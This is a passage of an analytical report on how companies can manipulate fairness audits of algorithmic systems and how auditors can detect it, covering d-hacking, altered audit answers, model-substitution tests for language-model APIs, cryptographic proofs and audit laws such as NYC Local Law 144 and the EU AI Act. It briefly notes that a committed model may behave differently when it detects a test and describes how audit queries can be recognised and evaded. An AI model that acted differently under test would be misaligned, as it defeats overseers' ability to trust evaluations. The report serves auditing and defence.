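Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets, but a company that saw only the selected split would have thought it the fairest of the four. Similarly, one neural network had the smallest gap on a particular split of the Boston data but the largest on average. A developer who splits the data only once, as many do, may get a flattering split by chance.

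The German result mostly shows the limits of small test samples, which here contained only 200 people each. If half were women and the model approved 70% of everyone, chance alone would typically move the measured gap by about 6.5 points. A gap of 0.8 points on one split is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and average gaps of 8.1 and 9.2 points are too close to show that one type of model is worse than another.

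In Boston, chance in the test sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the best result and the average. With 551 people, half of them women, chance would typically move the gap by about 4 points at most, but the logistic regression's best result was more than 13 points below its average. The ten models probably differed too, because each had learned from different records. The average describes a way of building models, so the particular model that scored 6.7 may really have been fairer than the other nine. Black and colleagues don't report how that model did on new applicants, which would show whether a company would have been wrong to choose it.

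A model can also look fair because the company tested it in a different place from where it is used. Black and colleagues trained and tested models on applicants from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. They also trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.3 points, but its gap in Tennessee was 11.5 points, and two other models had smaller gaps there. The gap grew in all eight comparisons. A company that sells one product in many places could therefore publish an accurate result that most of its customers would not get.

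### Remedies for d-hacking

The easiest remedy is to treat fairness results as carefully as developers already treat accuracy. Black and colleagues want companies to measure the gap on several splits and publish a confidence interval. For the German data, an interval would have shown that the 0.8-point gap could easily have been 10 points. American courts often require people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming to be fair should meet a similar standard.

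They suggest that vendors give customers a simple tool to test the product on their own data, because several splits of the same data can't reveal how a model will behave somewhere else. A regulator could also run what they call a discrimination stress test on a set of imaginary applicants the company hasn't seen. They recommend refreshing this hidden test regularly, because companies can gradually adapt even to a test they can't see. This is the same reason for secrecy that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give, although here the company may be honest.

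They also propose that companies record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and register in advance how they will test it. Readers will interpret a gap of 0.8 points differently if they know it was the best of 40 results than if they think it was the only one. But the record has to come from the company, and a dishonest company could leave out the failures.

### Costs that the simulations leave out

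Manipulation takes little computing power. For a dataset of 20,000 people, the methods in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* took from under a minute to about 20 minutes. The authority's slowest test took about half a minute on a sample of 4,000. The direct cost of a manipulation can therefore be close to zero, but these figures don't measure the chance of detection or the penalty.

In the altered-answer experiments, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also assume that the company recognises every audit query and receives all of them before answering any. Achieving this may be the hardest step in practice. They chose the assumption as the worst case for the auditor, and they note that real auditors usually send their queries one at a time. A company that couldn't tell the auditor from its customers would have to give altered answers to some customers as well, or risk giving the auditor some honest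 ones. If it had to answer each query as it arrived, it could not calculate the smallest set of changes in advance.

A simulated company is also a single program that does what its author wants. At a real lender, someone would have to write the code that treats the auditor differently, and colleagues might review it. The system's logs could show two different answers for the same applicant. The 99 rejected samples might remain on a server, and an engineer who objected could take them to a regulator. These risks could make concealment much harder than in a simulation, where it takes a few minutes of computing, though Volkswagen's engineers kept their secret for years despite similar risks.

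These risks are much smaller for d-hacking. The company doesn't have to treat the auditor differently, and the people involved may not know that they have done anything misleading. Any records would show a team that tried many models and picked the one with the smallest gap. A lender would do the same if it were honestly looking for a less discriminatory model, as Upstart's monitor was.

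## Tests that reveal an altered system

In most of the simulations, the company's manipulation went undetected because the auditor had too little to compare the company's answers with. Some tests that provide a comparison need only ordinary user accounts, while others require the company to follow a special protocol, prove its calculations or release its code. The tests that demand the most from the company are not always the best at showing what users get.

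### Comparing audit answers with what users see

Large platforms often give auditors a dedicated interface, so the company knows that every query sent through it comes from an auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that an auditor who has only this interface cannot detect any manipulation that brings the result within the required limit. The company can send any list of answers that would pass the audit, and a company with a fair system might have sent the same list. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the company can alter those answers too.

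The auditor therefore needs a second source of information that the company does not control. The auditor can use private knowledge of the correct answers, but the paper's main suggestion is the interface that ordinary people use. The auditor sends cases to the audit interface, submits matching cases through ordinary accounts and counts the mismatched answers. Users can also donate records of decisions they have already received. The company can no longer change those records, but the volunteers may not be typical users.

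Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found significant differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. A comparison like this can show that an audit interface is unreliable, but not whether the company meant to deceive anyone.

Even an honest company will produce some mismatches, because two sources rarely record a case in the same way. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public page accepts only a CV. The auditor could guess gender from the last letter of the first name. This rule was right 94.2% of the time on French names.

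Suppose the lender from the earlier examples changes 30 of its 400 audit answers, and the auditor compares 200 of the 400 with answers from ordinary accounts. If the matching goes wrong 6% of the time, an honest lender would produce about 12 mismatches and rarely more than 18. This lender would produce about 25, and the auditor would catch it about nine times in ten. But if the lender had persuaded the auditor that the error rate was 13%, 25 mismatches would look normal. The auditor should therefore estimate the error rate from independent sources, such as a census, and never from figures the company supplies.

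The paper tests the method on a model that predicts incomes from US census data and gives women the favourable prediction only 24% as often as men. The simulated company changed enough of the women's answers to raise that ratio above 80% and pass an audit that used one source. With a budget of 750 queries, 127 cross-checks caught the manipulation 70% of the time, and about 340 caught it every time. The 70% figure is puzzling because the paper's formula gives almost 100% for those settings. Using about 340 queries for cross-checks also left the estimate of the fairness ratio with an error of 57%, so the auditor would know that the company had cheated but not how unfair its system was.

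The comparison also works only if the company treats the auditor's user accounts like anyone else's. Auditors can make the accounts harder to recognise by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary behaviour. If the company recognises them anyway, it can send the same altered answers through both sources.

### Testing which language model is answering

A language model often answers the same question differently each time, so an auditor can't simply compare two interfaces answer by answer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Researchers have developed such tests mostly to check resellers, which sell access to other companies' models and can save money by secretly serving cheaper ones. An auditor could use the same tests to compare the interface it was given with the one customers use.

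Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test a model's identity by asking it to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the choices with 1,000 stored answers per question from an interface it trusts. For the four models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time on average. But that average includes 15 wrong models for every right one, so the false-alarm rate of about 5% that the test allows would lower it by only 0.3 points.

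The test can also flag harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues kept the same DeepSeek model but added an instruction about style or format, such as answering in lower case, the test flagged the change at least 99% of the time. An auditor who compares a plain audit interface with a chatbot that has the company's standing instructions could easily mistake the effect of those instructions for a different model.

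Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, reduce this problem by asking a model about obscure facts at the edge of what it knows. On such questions, a model often repeats the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models give different answers. Under six combinations of instructions and settings, the test caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the right model. The 2024 test also caught all 60, but it raised false alarms in 29 of the 30 trials with the right model.

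A company might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by running a separate copy of the claimed model and calculating how improbable each answer would be from that model. Different settings tend to shift the probabilities of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The test therefore corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain very improbable. It works only if the auditor can obtain the claimed model's weights.

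| Test | What the auditor needs | Highest charge for one audit | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Stored answers from a trusted interface | $0.05 | Set to about 5% | Nearly all complete substitutions |
| Fang and colleagues | Stored answers from a trusted interface | $0.67 | None in 44 trials at normal settings | All 155 complete substitutions |
| Mei and colleagues | A copy of the model | $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of answers came from a substitute |

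The charges don't include the cost of preparing the stored answers, which is also small. There were no false alarms in 44 trials, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Substitution is much harder to detect when it affects only some of the answers. The 2024 test never caught a 10% substitution after Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate the same ordinary settings as their own test. Neither did a later test, which also needs a copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. Mei and colleagues' test performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform. With 200 short answers, it caught a 10% substitution 42% of the time. With long answers, it succeeded at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. This matters for audits because a company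 that reverses an update after an audit would be switching between two such similar versions.

When Fang and colleagues applied their test to 28 reseller services, it flagged seven, six of which claimed to offer Anthropic's Claude models. On the seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper option five times and the more expensive one once, which suggests that buyers of the cheaper option often got something different. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 24 unofficial reseller services failed an identity check and another three deviated substantially from the official model. These samples of resellers weren't random, and they can't be used to estimate how often developers swap models themselves. A flag also doesn't show whether a reseller used a cheaper model or added hidden instructions.

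The tests are cheap enough to repeat. If a service reveals the probabilities behind its answers, checking it every hour for version drift can cost as little as $0.14 a year, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

A company can pass an identity test and still manipulate an audit. If a lender changes 30 of a language model's decisions after the model has made them, both of its interfaces will still give the same answers when asked for their favourite colours. A company can also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. Fang and colleagues make this harder by generating new questions that look like ordinary requests, but they don't claim that their method works against a company that recognises every question.

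### Check queries

An auditor can look for changed decisions by including cases for which it already knows the deployed system's answer, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. These check queries give the audit a small second source of data. If the company's answer in the audit differs from the known one, something has changed.

Godinot and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on manipulation-proof audits, calculate how many check queries this takes. If the company changes $m$ of $n$ answers, the auditor has $k$ check queries and the company fails to recognise each one with probability $u$, the chance of detection is

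$$1 - \left(1 - u\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 400 queries split equally between two groups, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Five check queries that are 80% effective would catch this 2% of the time. Hiding a gap of ten percentage points takes 20 changes, which the same five queries would catch about 18% of the time.

The formula assumes that each check query is as likely as any other case to be among the changed answers. An auditor can do better by choosing cases that a cheating company would want to change. The lender that cuts its gap from 20 points to 5 changes 30 of the 120 refusals in the second group. If it picks those 30 at random, five check queries spread over all 400 cases would catch it about 27% of the time, while five among the 120 refusals would catch it about 67% of the time.

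A mismatch can occur without manipulation if the company has updated its system since the auditor obtained the first answer, or if the system's answers vary from one request to the next. The auditor should collect the known answers close to the audit and repeat questions whose answers vary. But the closer the earlier request is to the audit request, the more easily the company may notice that they match.

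### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding which cases the auditor will score. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the company answers them all. It then sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from all its answers, which commits the company to those answers without revealing them.

The auditor chooses its audit set at random from the candidates and looks up the answers using private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request for one entry, and the company's computer combines the request with the whole table without learning which entry was requested. Only the auditor can decrypt the result, which reveals nothing about the other entries.

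This is practical even for large audits. Looking up one answer took about a millisecond in a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. Preparing the table takes extra time, but the company doesn't have to change its model.

A company that wants to cheat must now make its answers look fair across all the candidates. It also needs a safety margin, because a random audit set may have a larger gap than the full table. Let $g$ be the gap it wants to hide, $\delta$ the risk of failing that it accepts, and $n_{\min}$ and $N_{\min}$ the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. According to the paper's theorem, the company can be confident of passing if it changes

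$$\left(g + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

answers. Suppose the auditor hides its 400 cases among 2,000, with groups of equal size, and the company wants to hide a gap of 0.10 and pass 95% of the time. The square root is then about 0.21, so the company changes about 310 answers, and five check queries catch it about 48% of the time. This example works only if the audit tolerates a gap above 0.21. With a stricter limit, the company could not create the required margin even by removing the whole gap.

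The paper presents 310 changes as a minimum, but its proof shows only that 310 are enough, so fewer may also work. Chance typically moves the measured gap in such a sample by about 5 points. Under the usual normal approximation, a margin of about 8 points would therefore let the company pass 95% of the time. The company would need about 180 changes for that margin, and the check queries would catch them about 31% of the time. Hiding the audit set still helps, but much less than the increase from 18% to 48% suggests.

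The improvement comes entirely from the safety margin. Without a margin, the company would change 100 of the 2,000 answers, the same 5% share as 20 of 400, and the check queries would again catch it about 18% of the time. But it would also fail the fairness test about half the time. Under the normal approximation, its best chance of both passing the fairness test and escaping the check queries is about 65%, compared with about 82% when it knows the audit set.

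Godinot and colleagues tested the method on data about credit-card customers, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech on Twitter. The simulated company had to hide half of its gap. The table shows five of their seven results, from tests that used 50 check queries and put half of the candidate cases in the audit set.

| Data and groups | Smaller group's share of candidates | Gap, in points | Changes if the audit set is known | Chance of detection | Changes if it is hidden | Chance of detection |
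|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 16.4 | 39 | 68% | 156 | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 14.8 | 20 | 44% | 79 | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 2.8 | 38 | 20% | 152 | 36% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 46% | 0.9 | 14 | 8% | 56 | 15% |
| Hate speech, language | 8% | 0.8 | 7 | 1.5% | 26 | 2.8% |

The results for hidden audit sets are also too favourable to the auditor. The theorem's safety margin was larger than the allowed gap in every case, so the paper assumed that the company removed the whole gap instead of half. This assumption alone doubles the share of answers the company changes. For race in COMPAS, a company would need only about 100 changes, by the normal approximation, to pass 80% of the time, which was the target in these tests. That would lower the chance of detection from 90% to about 77%.

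Detection is weakest for small groups and small gaps. In the hate-speech data, the company changed only 26 of 36,450 answers, and an auditor would need about 1,200 check queries to have an even chance of catching it. If the company made all its changes in the smaller group, where each one has the most effect, 50 check queries concentrated in that group would catch it about 29% of the time, compared with 2.8% if they were spread across the whole dataset.

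A hidden audit set also can't show that the company used its deployed version to fill in the table. The company could use a special, fair model for every candidate, and only the check queries would reveal this. The result may also not apply to real users if the candidates don't resemble them. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could avoid a shared list of candidates by sending encrypted cases that the model processes without decrypting, but this is still slow and usually requires changes to the model.

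### Proving which model produced an answer

Check queries test a few answers, but cryptography can tie every audit answer to one model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that is calculated from the model but doesn't reveal it. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) explains that verification fails if the company later changes what it committed to. The company then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing else about the model.

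These proofs used to be far too slow for large language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and proposes a much faster method that checks only a sample of the calculation. Each proof takes milliseconds but needs about 3.4 megabytes of data, and checking a sample gives less certainty than proving the whole calculation.

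Full proofs have also become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time that works out at about 0.02 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 32 billion parameters. A 500-token answer would take about 10 seconds to prove. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for the same size of model and answer, partly because of better hardware. *Sable* does not keep the model's weights secret, but it cites another system, FlashProve, that keeps them secret with a similar proving time. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for commercial language-model services in which the company fixes the weights at publication, before it makes any proof.

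Besides proving that its model gave certain answers, a company can prove that the model is fair. *FairProof* (2024) issues certificates that anyone can verify, but its experiments covered only small neural networks and tabular data. *FairZK* (2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates limits on how unfair the model can be from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, so the company has no audit set to tailor its answers to.

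Proving which model answered an audit does not prove that users get the same model. A lender could commit to a fair model, prove that it gave all 400 audit answers, and use another model for its customers, who receive no proofs. The audit would be wrong even though every proof was valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) finds gaps between the assumptions behind such certificates and real conditions.

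To close this gap, the lender would also have to use the same commitment to prove some of the answers it gives customers. If it used another model for 10% of customers and had to prove 50 randomly chosen answers after sending them, it would escape detection only about 0.5% of the time. But someone other than the lender would have to choose the 50 from a complete record of what customers received. The certificates of online fairness come closest to this, because they check fairness on data that arrives while the system is in use.

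Even a proof for every customer would leave some changes undetected. A company can add a filter or a manual decision after the model, which the proof doesn't cover. A single committed model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's software did. The proofs would still correctly show that the same model answered the auditor and the users.

Secure hardware offers similar evidence without a long mathematical proof. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Godinot and colleagues note that the practical demands of installing the hardware also limit its use in regulation. Like a cryptographic proof, the signature covers only the answers it was produced for, so a company could use the secure hardware for the auditor and ordinary servers for everyone else.

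### What released code shows

A system's code can show how it treats different people, which its outputs alone rarely explain. X, formerly Twitter, has published about 615,000 lines of code from the system that chooses which posts users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version from September 2025. They started from the feed and traced each decision back until they found its source or reached something X had not released.

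They reached 13 such dead ends, and these affected the most important decisions. To rank a post, the system predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it and so on, then multiplies each prediction by a weight. All 30 weights in the published code are set to 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, so X must run the system with other weights, which readers of the code can't see. The code can also remove posts that X's language model Grok has labelled as spam, but X published neither the model nor its instructions.

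The code was more useful for finding changes between releases. In 2023, the system multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for the accounts' followers and by two for other users. By 2025, X had removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input, but the code doesn't show whether this raises or lowers a post's score. Measurements of the feed could have revealed a change in how often these accounts appeared, but not that the explicit boosts were no longer applied.

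Old code can also mislead an auditor. The release contains 36 references to settings that it doesn't define, all in parts left over from 2023 that the current system never reaches. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these settings as missing information about the current system if they hadn't checked which parts were connected to the feed.

Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published. Even an exact match would not rule out a change made only for an audit, because X sets many values while the system is running and can give different groups of users different ones. A platform built this way could treat some accounts differently without changing its code. The release is also only a snapshot. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but X made only two substantive updates to this public code after its first release. In January 2026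 it published a separate, rewritten version, which the audit doesn't cover.

Bekavac and Mayer recommend using the dead ends as a list of what to request from X, such as the weights in use and the logs showing which parts of the system are active. Researchers could then use test accounts to check whether those parts affect the feed as the code suggests.

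## Audit laws in practice: notice, timing and disclosure of changes

Several of the tests that reveal an altered system need records or access that only the company can provide. A company with something to hide has no reason to volunteer them, but a law can require it to provide them. New York City's Local Law 144, the best-studied law of this kind, has required many employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their hiring software since July 2023. The law still lets the employer decide much of what the auditor measures and, in practice, often whether anyone sees the result.

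### What New York's auditors measure

The law covers software that scores or screens candidates for hiring or promotion and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The law binds only employers, although most of them rent the tool from a vendor.

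The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often, a ratio like the one Upstart's monitor used. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so that women have a ratio of 0.8. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Employers do not have to take any specific action after a bad result, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

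If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large disparity. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, they might be 16 men and 4 women, a ratio of 0.25.

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning the tool's real results for past applicants. This helps protect against changes made only for the audit, because the employer can't improve past results without falsifying records.

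### Choosing the data and the moment

The employer can still influence which past results the auditor counts. The city sets no rule on the period and asks only that the summary explain any limit. Suppose a tool advances 40% of men all year, but advances 24% of women until an update at the start of October and 36% afterwards. If equal numbers apply each month, an audit of the whole year gives women a ratio of 0.68, while an audit of October to December gives 0.90. The October to December figure is the better guide if the update was a lasting repair, and the full-year figure is better if the employer reverses the update in January. A reader needs to know when the tool changed to choose between them, but the city does not require the summary to include that date.

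Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. One auditor said of the data that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditor would never do so. Other interviewees described clients who reacted to a bad result by looking for different data. One client first responded that it must have sent the wrong data. Some clients shared little at first, then gave full access after initial results showed a problem.

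More data can correct an error, but if clients look for it only when they dislike the result, the published figures will be too favourable on average, just as they would be if a developer reported only the best of several benchmark scores. Groves and colleagues also heard of a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, although the city forbids auditors to use inferred data.

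The city also lets an employer rely on an audit that pools applicant data from several employers using the same tool, as long as that employer contributes some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 published reports up to November 2024, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.

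If there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports did so, and another 9% did not make clear what kind of data they used. Two of the audits that used test data gave no evidence of how the tools treat real applicants. In one, the applicants were fictitious and their scores came from a random number generator. In the other, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

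Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ other applicants might belong to it, the group's true selection rate is between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

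In the example with 100 men and 100 women, 50 further applicants of unknown sex could put the women's rate between 27% and 60%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the women's ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check this way might be below 0.8. That assumes all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the share would fall to 28%.

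The city's guide does not mention updates, so an employer could also install a new version the day after the audit and rely on the old result for almost twelve months. Renewing the audit may do little to reveal such a change. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a different ratio in the second year reflected a different tool. Some employers and auditors had also posted the new report at the old web address, erasing the earlier one.

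### Choosing silence

An employer can avoid these questions by publishing nothing. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

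The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email. An employer can also decide that the law does not apply to it, because the legal definition depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Their sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work.

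The industry was partly responsible for the loose definition. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for a narrower law. They also found that civil society groups had warned that the words "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, but the city kept that wording.

There is also some evidence that employers hold back bad results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the interviews thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level in at least one category.

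In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the low failure rate in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, because each audit contains many ratios. Those reports had about 30 each, and if the nine failures in 386 ratios were spread at random, about half of reports that size would contain at least one. Both results fit auditors' impression that many tools fall short somewhere, but neither shows what the unpublished audits found.

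Employers have a legal reason to stay silent. A published ratio below 0.8 can help an applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Before the law existed, the auditor Cathy O'Neil said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix.

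The city has done little to change this calculation. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

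The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year. If an employer's chance of getting caught is one in 17, the expected fine for a year of nondisclosure is at most about $32,000. The review covered too few companies to establish the true chance, and the 17 breaches were only possible ones. The chance may also have risen since. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI carries out the audits that the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

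### HireVue and the choice of scope

Local Law 144 prescribes a formula, but in a voluntary audit the company and the auditor have to agree on what to examine. The company may also describe the result more broadly than the auditor did. Critics accused HireVue of doing this in January 2021, when it announced the results of the audit it had commissioned from O'Neil's firm, ORCAA.

ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It warned in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that this use was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue's announcement (2021) called it "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias. The bracketed word replaced "The" in ORCAA's text, and ORCAA's report excluded the assessments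 HireVue tailors to individual clients.

HireVue replied that it had published the report and that its announcement had named the type of assessment. Its chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use, and that this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. The claim about overlap may be true, but it is HireVue's judgement about its own business, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for ORCAA's finding.

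ORCAA's report documents HireVue's changes unusually well. For each problem, it lists what the company had done before the audit, what it had done since, and what it still planned to do. But ORCAA accepted the company's word that it had made the changes.

HireVue sent about 5% of candidates' videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then let the algorithm score these answers, which closed the gap in review rates. The report does not include the scores these candidates now receive, so it is unclear whether the change helped them.

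HireVue had also begun to remove facial analysis before the audit. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, attributed the decision to negative press and an internal assessment. New candidate assessments no longer used facial analysis, but older ones kept it until their annual review. For a time, a candidate's facial movements could therefore affect the score at one HireVue customer but not at another.

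### How European law treats a changed system

New York's rules time audits by the calendar, whereas the EU's AI Act ties a new assessment to changes in the system. The Act classes software for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of such software must assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must also document the system's versions and relevant changes, and keep these records for ten years.

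National authorities can inspect without warning and obtain products under a cover identity. The cover identity matters most for changes made only for audits, because it lets an authority approach a company as an ordinary customer would.

The duty to reassess is weaker than it appears. For hiring and credit, the provider normally carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to test the original version or the changed one. The provider is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial. The Act sets no maximum for the gap between groups, so a lender that returned to stricter cut-offs after its assessment might argue that it still complied. Changes planned in advance do not count as substantial. This spares companies from repeating the assessment for every routine update, but it also gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly.

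These rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives their providers another reason to describe a change as minor.

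The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The EU's AI Office was due to take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers are expected to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers must send the AI Office a report on each model and update it if a change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

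The AI Office can also test a model itself, but it requests access from the developer and may discuss the request with them first. The developer would then know which queries came from the regulator, so the office would also need to collect answers through ordinary accounts to detect a change made only for the audit.

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year (*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, 2025) and publish the report. Each company chooses its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, but the fee cannot depend on the result and the company must change auditors after ten years. Companies must also assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. In an investigation, the European Commission can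 enter a company's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms without having to warn the company.

The same law would have made Meta's campaign in Japan easier to notice. It requires large platforms to keep each ad in a public database for a year after it last appeared. If a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, it must delete the content from the database but leave an entry giving the reason for the removal. An official who searched for a celebrity's name might still find no scam ads, but researchers could count the removals.

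| Rule | Must the company report changes? | Version records | Access without warning | When the test must be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | No | No | No | Every year |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Only to an outside assessor, if the system needs one | Yes | Yes, for national authorities | After a substantial modification, usually by the provider itself |
| EU code for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, to the AI Office, if they affect the safety case | Yes | No | When a change undermines the safety case, and normally every six months |
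| Digital Services Act | Only through risk assessments | No general duty | Yes, for the Commission | Every year |

American states have passed related laws that do not require independent audits. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain. Colorado's law against biased algorithms in insurance, which Groves and colleagues mention, has been in force since November 2023. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses changes to AI systems more directly. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one.

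### Audits that allow for deception

None of these laws makes clear how much deception an audit should be able to withstand. In a January 2026 proposal from the AI auditing institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state this in every audit of a leading AI developer, using one of four assurance levels.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal about deception | Estimated cost |
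|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly through queries to several versions | Almost nothing, because auditors largely accept the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
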